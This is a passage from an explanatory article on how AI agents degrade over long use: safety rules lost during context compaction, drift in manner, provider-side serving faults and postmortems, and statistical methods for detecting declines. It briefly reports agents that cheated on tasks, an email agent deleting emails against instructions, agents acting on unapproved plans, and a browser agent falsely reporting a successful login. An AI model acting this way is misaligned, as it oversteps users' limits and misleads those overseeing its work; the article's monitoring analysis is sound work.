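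The 81% average also combines different rates for different kinds of instruction. Compaction dropped 6% of users' descriptions of what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files, but the invoice agent would find nothing in them about asking before it enters a large bill.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In the configuration files, only 10% of the safety rules remained after five rounds, partly because the test cut off any summary that exceeded its length limit before counting the rules. In the programming task, summaries were missing an average of 0.9 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.7 after the thirtieth. Some of that rise may reflect the mix of models, because the GPT models lost more rules than Claude Opus 4.6 and probably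 accounted for most of the runs with many compactions.

The problem barely showed in task scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues also found that agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so a rule lost in compaction cannot explain why they began. Counts of lost rules therefore should not be read as counts of violations.

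Prohibitions can also weaken without compaction. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but followed rules requiring an action every time. The proposed explanation is that following a requirement leaves an example in the conversation for the model to copy, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves none.

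### Keeping rules outside the summary

The easiest remedy is to put a rule outside the text that gets compacted. When Chen placed rules in a system message that the harness preserved, compaction caused no extra violations. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rules were in a user's message and by 45 points when they were in a memory entry. Copying the rules back into the context after every compaction also reduced violations to zero in the main test, and added about 47 tokens.

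A person or a program first has to identify the rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the rules rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

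Zerhoudi and colleagues instead label every line of an agent's instructions by type, keep rules and procedures word for word, and compress the rest. Over five rounds, this preserved 96% of the rules that the labelling program had recognised. One version of the program recognised only 62% of rules phrased as statements of fact, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", but a different way of labelling raised this to 90%. Owners would therefore do better to write "never enter an invoice above €2,000 without asking me" than "invoices above €2,000 are my decision".

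An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. In the email experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction. At least one of the summaries had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting emails, and a summary like that conflicts with the repeated instruction. For actions that are hard to undo, the harness itself could require the owner's approval.

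### Changes in manner

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) cites user reports of agents that lose their established tone after compaction or act on plans still awaiting approval. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in manner using 57 real Claude Code and Codex sessions, mostly software work.

Asking an agent about itself in the middle of a job could change how it behaves afterwards. The researchers therefore copy the conversation at a chosen point, ask a question on the copy and then discard it. One of the 25 questions asks for the model's favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might choose Python. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it matches the usual assistant manner. The drift gap is

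drift gap = score after meaningless filler text − score after the real session

The filler has the same length and number of turns as the session, so length alone should not produce a gap.

The researchers tested 23 models on one long Claude Code session, and 17 had gaps of at least 0.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. Most of the models were reading another model's work, so their gaps may differ after sessions of their own. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

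Across the 57 sessions, the change in manner was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Compaction made little difference to it. The average change over 169 compactions was −0.03 points, within the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no effect. The users' complaints could still be accurate, because the test measures how models talk about themselves rather than whether they keep a tone a user has set.

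The average size of the effect is also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5's average gap across the sessions was 0.165 points when scored by the main judge. Judges from five model families disagreed even on the direction of the change, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. They agreed more on which models changed most.

A stated preference for Python does a user no harm, but a change in the format or length of replies could break a program that expects one command. When asked for a single command with no introduction, the four Anthropic models in the main comparison broke the format more often after the real session than after the filler. Several other models kept to the format but wrote much longer replies, in the most extreme cases at least ten times as long. These tests used older models without tools, and newer ones often followed strict formats almost perfectly. When models had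 tools, the real history made the next tool call more accurate, because it contained the file names and errors the agent needed.

A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all models. But on new formats it worked no better than an unrelated exchange with the same structure, so the interruption may matter as much as the reminder's content.

### Does drift keep growing?

The early and then steady change in manner fits an older finding that drift can level off. In *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), three open-weight models with between 7 and 70 billion weights took part in conversations of about eight to ten turns, mostly playing the customer in τ-bench. At each turn, the researchers measured the divergence D between the model's probabilities for the next words and those of GPT-4.1. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

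change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, D tends to move toward −a/b, where it settles. For Llama 3.1 8B, this value was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers repeated the customer's goal during the conversation.

The divergence did not grow steadily in these conversations, which counts against the idea that drift must accumulate. The negative slope adds little further evidence, because it would appear even if D only fluctuated randomly around a fixed average. The level of divergence partly reflects differences between these models and GPT-4.1 that were present from the first turn. Ten-turn conversations also provide little evidence about how an agent will behave on its hundredth task.

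*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) covers a much longer period, but only in simulation. It simulates 847 workflows run by teams of agents over the equivalent of 3 to 18 months. It reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6%, and it is often cited for the claim that agents drift after a median of 73 interactions. These numbers follow from the assumptions built into the simulation, so they cannot show how soon a deployed agent will drift, or whether it will.

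The paper's Agent Stability Index may still be useful as a list of things to monitor. It combines twelve measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable:

index = 0.30 × consistency of responses + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination between agents + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

Each of the four parts is the average of three measures, such as the order of tool calls or how often a person has to step in. The figure of 73 interactions marks when the index fell below 0.85, but the paper's own rule for declaring drift is a value below 0.75 in three successive windows. The index also penalises some improvements. If the invoice agent learned to finish in thirty rounds instead of sixty, its tool calls would change and its score could fall.

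The measurements on real models cover only single sessions or repeated compression of one text. The trading runs are continuous, and the 57 coding sessions are separate cases rather than successive weeks of one agent's work. AgingBench covers 50 sessions, but it tests memory for facts. The evidence that loss accumulates is strongest for rules under repeated compaction. None of these experiments has tested whether a real agent that starts a new session every Friday still asks about large invoices after a year.

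## How can an agent get worse when its model has not changed?

The company that supplies the building firm's agent will update it many times over a year. A mistake in the harness or in the machines that run the model can make the agent worse even though the weights stay the same.

A provider can also replace a model's weights without changing its name. Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic says it gives a model a new version number whenever its weights change. But a customer who chooses a product rather than a particular model version may still get a new model without asking for one.

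### A new model under an old name

In 2023, OpenAI's customers could not easily tell when the models behind ChatGPT had changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June releases of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. In separate tests, the models had to decide whether a number was prime and count the "happy" numbers in a short range. Whether a number is happy depends on the squares of its digits. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent.

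| Test | Model | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | GPT-4 | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Happy numbers | GPT-4 | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 30.6 | 48.2 |

GPT-4 got much worse at both, while GPT-3.5 got better. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 declined.

Critics replied that the study had found changes in habits and formatting, not a loss of ability. They were largely right about the prime numbers. The June release of GPT-4 did not follow the request to reason and answered "No" to almost every number. Its average reply was 4 characters long, down from 638 in the earlier release, and it scored about 50% because half the numbers were not prime. When the researchers left out the request for reasoning, the two releases scored 59.6% and 51.0%, a gap of 9 points instead of 33. The programming test counted a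 reply as correct only if it ran exactly as written, so extra formatting around a working program made it fail. Both models made more formatting mistakes in June.

A customer can often fix a formatting problem with a clearer prompt or a few lines of code, but neither will restore a lost ability. Until it is fixed, either problem will break software that passes the replies straight to another program.

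### Faults in the servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a decline in August and September 2025 caused by the machines and software running its models. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a context window of a million tokens, and the replies were worse. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so an agent that started on the wrong one could stay there for many rounds of its loop.

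Two more faults appeared in the last week of August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. Willison says the resulting decline in Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours. The other sometimes made the software exclude the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed its cause. The fault came and went depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

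Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The pass rate can then stay level while the agent takes more steps to reach the same result. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve customers.

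### OpenAI's search for a cause

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed it. A fault in the way the system constrained the model's output made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When an edit to a file failed, the agent sometimes deleted the file and created it again, and an interruption between the two steps could cause trouble.

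Part of the decline came from how people used the product. A growing share of sessions went through compaction, and the team's tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction. OpenAI changed the procedure to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning advising users to start new conversations. A user whose sessions had grown longer over the autumn could see a real decline even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

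The investigation also missed a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user called johnzfitch, describes a security measure, shipped on 1 October, that removed certain settings from the programs Codex started. On some computers, those settings tell programs where to find fast libraries for mathematics or graphics processors. Without the settings, programs often used slower methods without warning. One calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026 and credited the user in its release notes.

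Tibo reports that the team had tested every version of the Codex program since 0.40, including 0.43, the first with this fault. The tests showed no decline, perhaps because the test machines did not depend on the missing settings. A provider's tests can miss a fault that appears only on customers' computers, even when they cover the faulty version.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The most detailed public account of such a decline is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026 after weeks of complaints. It traces them to three changes:

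| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on the length of replies in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

All three changes were in the software around the model. They affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, which customers' own programs use to call the model directly. A tester who sent questions through the API would have found nothing wrong.

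The first change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, deliberately trading some quality for speed. Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it acts, and at the high setting Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. The company announced the new default inside the product and made the setting easier to find, but most users left it at medium. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff and restored high effort as the default.

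The second began as an attempt to save time and money. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model has a record of why it made earlier edits. To avoid processing a long history again at every step, the system keeps a temporary copy, called a cache, and discards it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic intended the harness to delete older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the first request cheaper. A bug made the harness delete it at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a job, the harness deleted even the reasoning from that job. Claude kept working without a record of its reasons, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached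 their usage limits faster than expected.

For the third change, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction when it released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and used ablation, which meant removing individual lines of the system prompt to measure their effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the instruction for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it.

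### Why nobody inside noticed

Anthropic did not catch the fault that discarded reasoning through human or automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, or use by its own staff. Many employees were using a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault harder to find. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause. When they later ran Anthropic's automated reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the error if it was given all the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

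The fault also occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. A benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session could run any number of tasks without triggering it. A test that carries the conversation from task to task would also miss it, unless the test paused for long enough. If the building firm's agent kept one conversation going all year, however, it would resume each Friday after a week idle. It might then decide at the tenth invoice that a credit note cancels an earlier bill, and by the fifteenth no longer have access to its reasons. To catch such a fault, a tester has to reproduce the age and pauses of a real session as well as its tasks.

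The timing made user reports hard to interpret. Two of the changes overlapped for about twelve days, and each affected a different group of people. For six days in April, none of the three was active. Anthropic says it began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

It promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the system prompt changes. Changes that might make the model less capable will reach users gradually, after a longer trial period. These measures should help with faults like the length limit. The published list does not mention tests on old or idle sessions, although staff are more likely to run into faults in those sessions by accident if more of them use the public build.

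Some users doubted Anthropic's explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports speculation that the company was short of computing power and had cut quality to save it. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure but said it never degrades its models on purpose. The lower effort setting and the deletion of old reasoning both saved computing power, so the published facts are consistent with either account.

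InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports a further complaint, not covered in the post-mortem, that Claude Code passes some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect, and that only detailed logs show it. One user pointed out that a person at the keyboard notices a drop in quality, whereas in automated work such drops are "silent until 3 tasks downstream". The invoice agent works alone, so the firm would probably not notice a drop until later tasks were affected.

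### The same tasks every day

Customers can also watch for a decline themselves. MarginLab, which has no ties to the model developers, set up a public tracker after the post-mortem of September 2025. According to qwesr123, in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the tracker runs Claude Code every day on a selected subset of SWE-Bench Pro, the software problems that Froger and colleagues used. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* stresses that it uses the public command-line program with no custom harness. It can therefore detect a new default or system prompt, which a test through the API would miss.

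The tasks stay the same, but the tracker runs only 50 of them a day, so a one-day change in the score has to be about 14 points to be statistically significant. Weekly and monthly averages can reveal smaller declines if they last. The limit on reply length lasted four days, or about 200 attempts, which is too few to detect a 3% drop.

The tracker also switches to the latest release and the strongest model as they appear. Opus 4.7 and the length limit were both introduced on 16 April, so a tracker that switched models that day could not have separated their effects. The tracker would also be unlikely to trigger a fault that requires an idle session, because it runs separate coding tasks.

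### A user's own logs

The other approach is to study the records of real work. In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo filed a public complaint with an analysis of Claude Code logs. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies her as a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the analysis to Ben Vanik, who published it in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) and had Claude write the text. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April.

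| Measure | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These records show how the agent worked, which a pass rate cannot. The agent was reading less and the user was stopping it more and more often, which suggests that the quality of its work had fallen. Reading less is not always a fault, since Opus 4.6 also opened fewer files in Froger and colleagues' persistent sessions and succeeded almost as often.

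The cause is much less certain. benvanik blamed reduced reasoning and linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. He named two other changes that could have reduced reasoning: the lower default effort in early March, and a mode, introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, in which the model decides how long to think.

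InfoQ finds that the symptoms in the audit closely match the three causes in the post-mortem, but the dates match poorly. The number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the first week of February to 2.8 in the third, before any of the three changes. The fault that discarded reasoning was present only in the last week of the data, and the limit on reply length came after the data ended. The steepest part of the decline was closer to the arrival of Opus 4.6 and its new way of reasoning, so the model itself may have changed.

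The work changed as well. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In March, he expanded to between five and ten or more sessions across ten projects. Most of the January logs were lost, so the standard for good performance rests on about two weeks of data. The figures for that period are also hard to reconcile, because the audit counts 1,498 model requests for all of February, but its percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls by 12 February.

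Laurenzo's logs contain thousands of times more detail than a daily pass rate, and they come from the long sessions in which some faults appear. MarginLab has far less data but, unlike the logs, can rule out a change in the work. A user with such logs could get some of both advantages by saving a few dozen finished jobs, along with the code as it stood before each one, and rerunning them when the agent seems to get worse. Laurenzo said that the same prompts reproduced the problem, but the audit reports no comparison of those reruns with January's results.

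## How many runs does it take to detect a decline?

A tracker that runs 50 tasks a day has little chance of noticing a 3% drop that lasts four days, because its score also moves by chance. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each of n independent tasks, its observed success rate has a standard error (its typical distance from p) of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true success rate p. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 7.1 points, so the 95% interval is about ±14 points. An agent that has not changed can easily score 58% on Monday and 44% on Tuesday.

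### The price of a 3-point drop

Testers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. To meet both conditions with a two-sided test, the real change has to be at least 2.8 standard errors. For two periods with n runs in each, this gives

n = 2.8² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

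Detecting a fall in success rate from 54% to 51% takes about 4,340 runs before the change and the same number after it. At 50 runs a day, each period lasts 87 days. Detecting a fall twice as large takes about a quarter as many runs. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the success rate is constant within each period, and that the tester knows when the change happened and tests for it once. *evalci* (2026), an open Python library, does such calculations.

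The building firm has only 52 Fridays a year, so it should count correct invoices rather than correct weeks. Suppose the agent handles 60 invoices a week and its accuracy falls from 98% to 94%. By the same formula, the firm needs to check about 370 invoices from before the drop and another 370 from after it, or roughly six weeks' worth each.

### Running the same tasks again

The formula treats every run as a new task drawn at random. A tracker that repeats the same 50 tasks has less noise, because the tasks are never harder on one day than on another. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average is 52.5%, and the formula gives a variance of 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.249 for one result. But 0.181 of that comes from the difference between easy and hard tasks, which is the same every day. The remaining 0.069, the average of 0.95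 × 0.05 and 0.10 × 0.90, comes from variation between runs of the same task. The standard error for 50 tasks is then 3.7 points, and the interval is about ±7 points instead of ±14.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two parts data noise and prediction noise. The narrower interval is the right one for deciding whether the agent has changed on these 50 tasks. A claim about programming in general also has to account for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which running the same 50 more often will not reduce.

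Another way to remove the differences between tasks is to pair the results, comparing each task's outcome before the change with its outcome after. If a share d of the pairs disagree, the number of pairs needed to detect a small change is approximately

n = 2.8² × d / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

If 20% of pairs disagree, detecting the 3-point fall takes about 1,740 pairs, or 35 days in each period. Two runs of a task with success probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the agent with easy and hard tasks would have about 14% of its pairs disagree and need only 1,200 pairs. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have half its pairs disagree and need about 4,360, so pairing would save nothing. Pairing removes the same noise as a fixed task set, so a tester who uses both cannot count the saving twice.

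*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test for paired results. The test ignores tasks with the same outcome both times and compares the number of new failures with the number of new successes. If an agent fails ten tasks that it used to solve and solves two that it used to fail, the p-value is the chance of getting at least ten heads in twelve tosses of a fair coin. That chance is 1.9%, which is fairly strong evidence of a decline.

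The number of changed outcomes is, on its own, poor evidence of a decline. When Kübler and colleagues reran a small Llama model on about 25,000 questions without changing anything, 1.3% of its results flipped between right and wrong. Two compressed versions of the model flipped on 8.7% and 9.0% of questions, but only the second had become less accurate, by 0.8 points. The test distinguished them because it takes into account whether each result flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

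They also suggest leaving out tasks that never flip, since these add to the cost of testing but provide no evidence. In ten runs of a set of 12,032 questions, 5,604 never flipped, and the remaining questions captured most of the flips that compression later caused. This advice suits testing small changes to a model better than monitoring a working agent, because if an agent has solved a task a hundred times in a row, just two sudden failures are evidence of a serious fault.

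### Noise that looks like drift

One developer ran a browser agent based on Llama-3.3-70B on the same login task in eight sessions, with the same code and prompt. The agent sometimes logged in, clicked "Logout" and reported success. It failed in 2 of 10 runs in the first session, followed by 4 of 10, 1 of 10, 5 of 10, 6 of 10, 4 of 10, 4 of 9 and 8 of 20. The failure rate ranged from 10% to 60%, and the developer concluded that it was unstable.

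A chi-square test checks whether a single constant rate could produce such a spread. The agent failed in 34 of 89 runs, or 38.2%. For each session of n runs, the tester compares the observed failures with that rate and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (failures − 0.382n)² / (n × 0.382 × 0.618)

The total is about 7.6. Eight sessions with one estimated rate leave 7 degrees of freedom, so the total for an unchanging agent would average 7. Chance alone would produce 7.6 or more about 37% of the time. The range widened as the runs accumulated, which surprised the developer, but the gap between the best and worst session normally grows with more sessions. The pooled estimate, 38% ± 10 points, gets more precise as sessions are added.

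These data do not show that the agent was stable either. It failed in 30% of runs in the first four sessions and 45% in the last four. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 35. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends reporting how large a change the data can't rule out, as the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For the login task this is ±32 points, so eight sessions rule out very little. If the invoice agent asks about all 40 large invoices in a year, its true rate of breaking the rule could still be as high as 7%.

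Kaplan also recommends a null test, in which the tester measures the same model twice and checks that the difference in scores is about zero. In 40 such tests of one set of questions, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero twice, as expected. But the unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. If scores also vary this way between days, an interval based only on the number of tasks will be too narrow, so a tester should run an unchanged agent for a while to see how much its score moves.

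### Checking every day

A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has that risk each time someone runs it. Over 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup> = 79%

Dividing the 5% threshold by 30 brings the overall risk of a false alarm back to about 5%. But a single day's score then has to differ from its usual level by 12 points rather than 7 to be flagged, even with the less noisy set of tasks.

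Testing after every result can produce many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied an ordinary test to a rolling window of graded answers, repeated it with each new answer, and got a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

Factories have long used the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, to watch for small lasting changes. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces it to work by Page in 1954. To detect a fall, the tester keeps a running total:

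C<sub>t</sub> = max(0, C<sub>t−1</sub> + μ<sub>0</sub> − k − x<sub>t</sub>), starting from C<sub>0</sub> = 0

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the score on day t, μ<sub>0</sub> is the normal score, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. Good scores reduce the total towards zero, and an alarm is triggered when the total reaches a threshold h. The table uses invented scores with μ<sub>0</sub> = 54, k = 2 and h = 18.

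| Day | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 |
| 3 | 48 | 6 |
| 4 | 52 | 6 |
| 5 | 48 | 10 |
| 6 | 48 | 14 |
| 7 | 50 | 16 |
| 8 | 48 | 20 (alarm) |

No single score is more than 6 points below normal, so none would be significant by itself. If daily scores have a standard error of 3.7 points, this chart gives a false alarm about once every three years on average. It detects a lasting 3-point fall after about 16 days.

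Those figures hold only if the tester knows the normal score exactly. An estimate from a week of runs has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the estimate is too high by that amount, false alarms occur roughly every 11 weeks instead.

An agent may also have no normal period from which to estimate a baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a decline in long conversations that began at the first turn. The researchers then removed this decline, leaving only drift that they had scheduled. They tuned a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. It detected the drift in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. Runs with resets can supply a separate baseline, but these results suggest that the tester should set the threshold for each agent individually.

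### Tests that allow constant checking

Some newer tests keep their stated error rate however often the tester checks the results. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Suppose the agent's normal success rate is 54% and the tester bets that it has fallen to 44%. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.44 / 0.54, or about 0.81, and each failure multiplies it by 0.56 / 0.46, or about 1.22.

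If the success rate is still 54%, these bets are fair and the stake does not grow on average. An alarm that goes off when the stake reaches 20 then has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, even if the tester checks the stake after every run for years. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid and the running stake an e-process. If the rate has fallen to 44%, the stake reaches 20 after about 150 runs. Detecting a fall to 51% takes about 1,660 runs, with the bets adjusted for the smaller drop.

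The stake also shrinks while the agent is healthy. After 1,000 normal runs, the fixed bets above would typically leave about two billionths of the original stake, and the test would have to win back the loss before it could detect a later decline. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions a variant called an e-detector, which is designed to find changes that begin partway through monitoring.

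Researchers have begun to use these tests on language models. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) applies them to repeated full runs of a fixed benchmark, so a tester can compare models after each run. In Li's experiments, an e-process raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams and detected a real change of model version in 97% of the streams that had one. A Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM, raised false alarms in 8% of unchanged streams and detected the change in only 8% of changed streams.

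Today's result can depend on yesterday's if an agent keeps its history. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests defining a change in terms of how likely each result is given everything before it. The simple bets above don't do this, because they use the same 54% whatever has already happened.

### Tasks in one session fail together

If the invoice agent writes a bad script early on a Friday, many of that day's invoices may fail for the same reason. Sixty invoices then contain less information than sixty independent ones. Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

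design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks in a session, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two tasks in the same session. With 60 invoices and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 3.95. The firm would need about 1,470 invoices from each period instead of 370, and collecting them would take nearly six months of Fridays instead of six weeks.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect in maths problems made from templates. The average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates were equally narrow in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time instead of 95%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already argued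 for adjusting standard errors when questions are related.

One remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole sequences. With 20 sequences, the tester draws 20 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn sequence keeps all its tasks and their matching runs with resets. The tester calculates the sequential gap for this sample and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The range of the middle 95% of these gaps is the 95% confidence interval.

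Froger and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap for their sequential gaps, but they had only 11 sequences from SWE-Bench Pro. The method's intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few clusters. In Qiu's tests, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time when 40 programming tasks came from two projects.

The published interval for Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a gap of −0.8 ± 0.9 points, shows a sign of this problem. Based on the share of issues that the model solved in some runs but not others, random variation alone should produce an interval of about ±1.7. DeepSeek v4 Pro's loss of 6.1 points is large enough that it would still indicate a decline if its interval were widened by a similar amount.

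Froger and colleagues also report nine gaps. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 37%. DeepSeek v4 Pro's loss on SWE-Bench Pro is convincing even allowing for this, but its loss on GAIA2 Search becomes borderline.

### When the ruler changes

More runs do not help if the grading has changed. Many evaluations use a language model as the grader, and its provider can update that model too. When Li replaced one Gemini grader with a newer version, most scores for the same answers rose, by up to 7 points on a 100-point scale. That could hide a 3-point decline. A stricter grading prompt lowered most scores by 4 to 23 points, which would look like a serious decline in an agent that had not changed.

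Li has the current grader regularly re-mark a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The agent cannot affect these old answers, so a growing gap between the grader's marks and the human marks must come from the grader. With 200 such answers and one regraded after every five new items, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs with the stricter prompt. With 50 answers and one regraded after every 20 items, it detected the milder version change in only 7% of runs.

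If the grader and the agent both change, the method is designed to identify the grader as the cause. The tester still has to check whether the agent has declined, for example by using one version of the grader to mark both old and new work.

A grader can also have a constant bias. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the choice among three graders accounted for 44% of the variance in an average safety score. In two applications, standard errors that ignored choices such as the grader and the prompt were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Grading more answers does not remove this error. The error matters less for measuring drift because, as Kaplan points out, a grader's constant biases cancel when it marks the work before and after a change. Keeping the same grader is therefore more important for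 tracking an agent than finding the best one.

If anchor tasks, a fixed set that the tester gives an agent repeatedly, leak into a new model's training data, the model may score well on them while doing worse on other work. Raj and colleagues note that leading models solved about 77% of SWE-bench in February 2026 but only 36% of SWE-bench-Live, a version with regularly updated tasks. The newer tasks may also be harder, so the gap suggests leakage but doesn't prove it. An agent that keeps its memory between runs can also learn the anchor tasks without any change to its weights.

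Finally, the mix of tasks can change. The agent that succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones averages 52.5% when half its tasks are hard, but 44% when 60% are, although it is just as good at each kind as before. The tester can avoid mistaking this for a decline by scoring each kind of task separately and combining the scores with fixed weights. In Qiu's tests on a set of maths problems, ordinary intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty varied, and 99% of the time when it was fixed.

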